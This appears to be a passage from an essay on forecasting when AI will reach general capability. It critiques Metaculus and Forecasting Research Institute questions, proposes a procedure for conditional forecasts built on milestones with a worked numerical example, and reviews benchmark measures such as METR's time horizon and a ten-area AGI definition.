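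The Decoder introduced the Metaculus questions as forecasts of a human-like AI that can flexibly solve challenging tasks. At the time, the forecast for the weaker question was January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier and 2050 in early 2020. By late 2025 it had moved back to October 2027. January 2026 passed without the question resolving, and later that year Metaculus showed September 2027. Someone who read these as dates for human-like AI would have changed their expectations by decades, though the forecasts depended partly on how soon a program might explore 24 rooms, one of the question's requirements.

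The Forecasting Research Institute's question is much closer to what most people want to know. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as human labour. The question resolves when more than half of the institute's panel agrees that such a system exists.

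Three details affect how to read the medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

First, they are conditional. The median expert thinks there is an 80% chance that the panel will agree on this before 2100, and the date of 2050 applies only if it does. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. To reach an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to be 62.5%. The experts gave 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. (This is approximate, because the medians may come from different people.)

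Second, the word "every" makes the condition very strict. An AI could outperform most professionals in 95% of office occupations and still not meet it. So AI could have large effects on work long before 2050 even if the forecast is exactly right.

Third, a panel can vote that the event has happened well after it did. Panellists may disagree about what they have seen, though a vote is a reasonable way to settle a question that no single test can answer. Even the institute's own article describes the event differently in a footnote, as AI outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

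The panel answered in April and May 2026, before that autumn's mathematical results. Those results are a reason to move the predicted dates somewhat earlier, but the panel was predicting success in every office occupation, and the work in most of them is not much like proving theorems.

### A procedure

1. **Define the target.** Write down the event you care about before you think about milestones. "AGI" is too vague. "Most small firms that try an AI bookkeeper for a year keep it" is something we could check.

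2. **Choose several milestones that need different abilities, including ordinary ones.** For example, Epoch AI published forecasts for tasks from its own office. The forecaster gave AI a 10% chance of being able to copy an article from Google Docs to two websites by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. An earlier attempt had gone wrong at the footnotes. No newspaper will report success at this, so developers have little reason to train for it specially. Messier tests exist too. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a real café and a shop in which AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork, and counts the gap between clean and messy work among the biggest unresolved questions in the field.

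3. **Keep some tasks unseen.** Publish the type of task but not the particular cases, and if possible create the cases after the model has finished training. A wedding test could use couples who got engaged after the model's release.

4. **Fix the resolution rules.** State the deadline, the judge, the permitted human help, the number of attempts and the maximum cost. Then imagine the narrowest system that could pass and the most capable system that could fail. If either would embarrass you, change the rules.

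5. **Forecast the target with and without each milestone.** This is a conditional forecast. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute did this in a pilot survey, in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how fast AI would progress and affect society given several hypothetical evaluation results. Answering such questions in advance makes it harder to exaggerate a success or explain it away afterwards.

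The blog Second Thoughts proposes similar rules, and adds that a milestone should measure the thing of interest directly and be hard to pass by a fluke. It found only two candidates that met all its criteria: excelling at the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, and doing the laundry in an unfamiliar house. The laundry is a good choice, but the Putnam seems to fail the rule about direct measurement, because a mathematics contest is as much a proxy for useful work as the bar exam is.

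### A worked example

Suppose the forecast's target is that, by the end of 2030, most employers who try an AI for a year of general office work prefer it to a good human professional. The milestone is that AI solves another Millennium Prize Problem by the same date. The numbers in this example are invented.

A forecaster gives the milestone an 80% chance. She gives the target a 25% chance if the milestone is met and a 2% chance if it isn't, since a failure would suggest that AI progress had stalled. Her overall probability for the target is

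0.80 × 25% + 0.20 × 2% = 20.4%

So she is fairly confident that AI will reach the milestone but fairly doubtful that it will reach the target. If she hears that AI has solved the problem, she should raise her probability for the target from about 20% to 25%. Someone who treats the milestone as if it were the target would raise it to nearly 100%.

She would learn much more if the milestone were missed, which would lower her probability for the target by 18 points. We can measure how informative the milestone is by the average size of the change, which is 0.80 × 4.6 + 0.20 × 18.4, or about 7 points. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same idea with 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. One group put the risk at 20% and the other at 0.12%, and together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would, on average, change their beliefs most.

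Now she adds an ordinary milestone: by the end of 2030, AI organises weddings for 100 guests without human help, and at least eight couples out of ten are satisfied. Fast progress makes both milestones more likely, so she forecasts each combination of outcomes.

| Another Millennium problem | Weddings | Chance of this combination | Chance of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 37% |
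| Yes | No | 30% | 5% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 5% |
| No | No | 15% | 1% |

The overall chance of the target is still 20.4%, but success on the wedding milestone raises it to 34%, and failure lowers it to about 4%. The average change is 15 points, twice as much as for the theorem, so a forecaster who could follow only one of these milestones should follow the wedding one.

She should also give the milestones earlier deadlines than the target. If both fall due on 31 December 2030, a missed milestone gives no warning. The chance of reaching the target after a milestone is met also depends on timing. It is higher if a theorem is proved in 2027, with three years left for the rest of the progress she needs, than if it is proved in December 2030.

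### Broader measures

Some forecasters would rather follow a score that rises gradually, because a single lucky success affects it less and they can extrapolate its trend. Epoch AI reports that forecasters did well at predicting scores on several benchmarks in 2025. For a set of open-ended machine learning problems, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. For a set of software tasks, the median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. Those forecasts looked only about a year ahead, so they can't be compared fairly with the olympiad forecasts of 2022, but they suggest that benchmark trends are useful over short periods.

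A composite index, such as Epoch AI's capabilities index, combines many benchmarks, so no developer can raise it much by preparing for one test. Its use for forecasting is limited because nobody knows what happens at a score of, say, 170, and because it leaves out abilities that no benchmark measures.

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret, but its length depends on the success rate required. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the horizon at 80% success, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts expected eight hours by 2030 and the superforecasters by 2028, which now looks slow.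 But the horizon is measured on software tasks, so anyone interested in other work still has to estimate what eight hours would imply for it.

The most ambitious alternative is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. They define AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide this into ten areas based on the hierarchy of human abilities that grew out of Carroll's work:

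- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each area is worth 10% of the total score under this definition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Proving a theorem, however famous, can raise the score in only a few areas, so the definition protects well against the main mistake people make about prestigious tasks.

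The ten areas come from correlations among people, and Ilić and Gignac found that the abilities of language models don't divide in the same way. I think the list still works as an inventory of what an educated adult can do, because an inventory doesn't require machines to have the same mental structure as people. But anyone who uses it that way gives up the claim that a high score in one area predicts anything beyond it.

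With equal weights, a high total can also hide a serious weakness. A model with full marks in nine areas and none for storing memories would score 90%, even though it would forget every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the score in each area as well as the total. A safer milestone would require a minimum score in every area, such as 8 points out of 10.

The definition also leaves out physical skill and doesn't directly cover jobs. Its defenders can fairly answer that it is meant to describe cognitive ability, and that economic effects are a separate question. But a forecaster with an economic target then needs to estimate here too how likely the target is if an AI reaches the minimum in all ten areas, and how likely it is if the AI doesn't.
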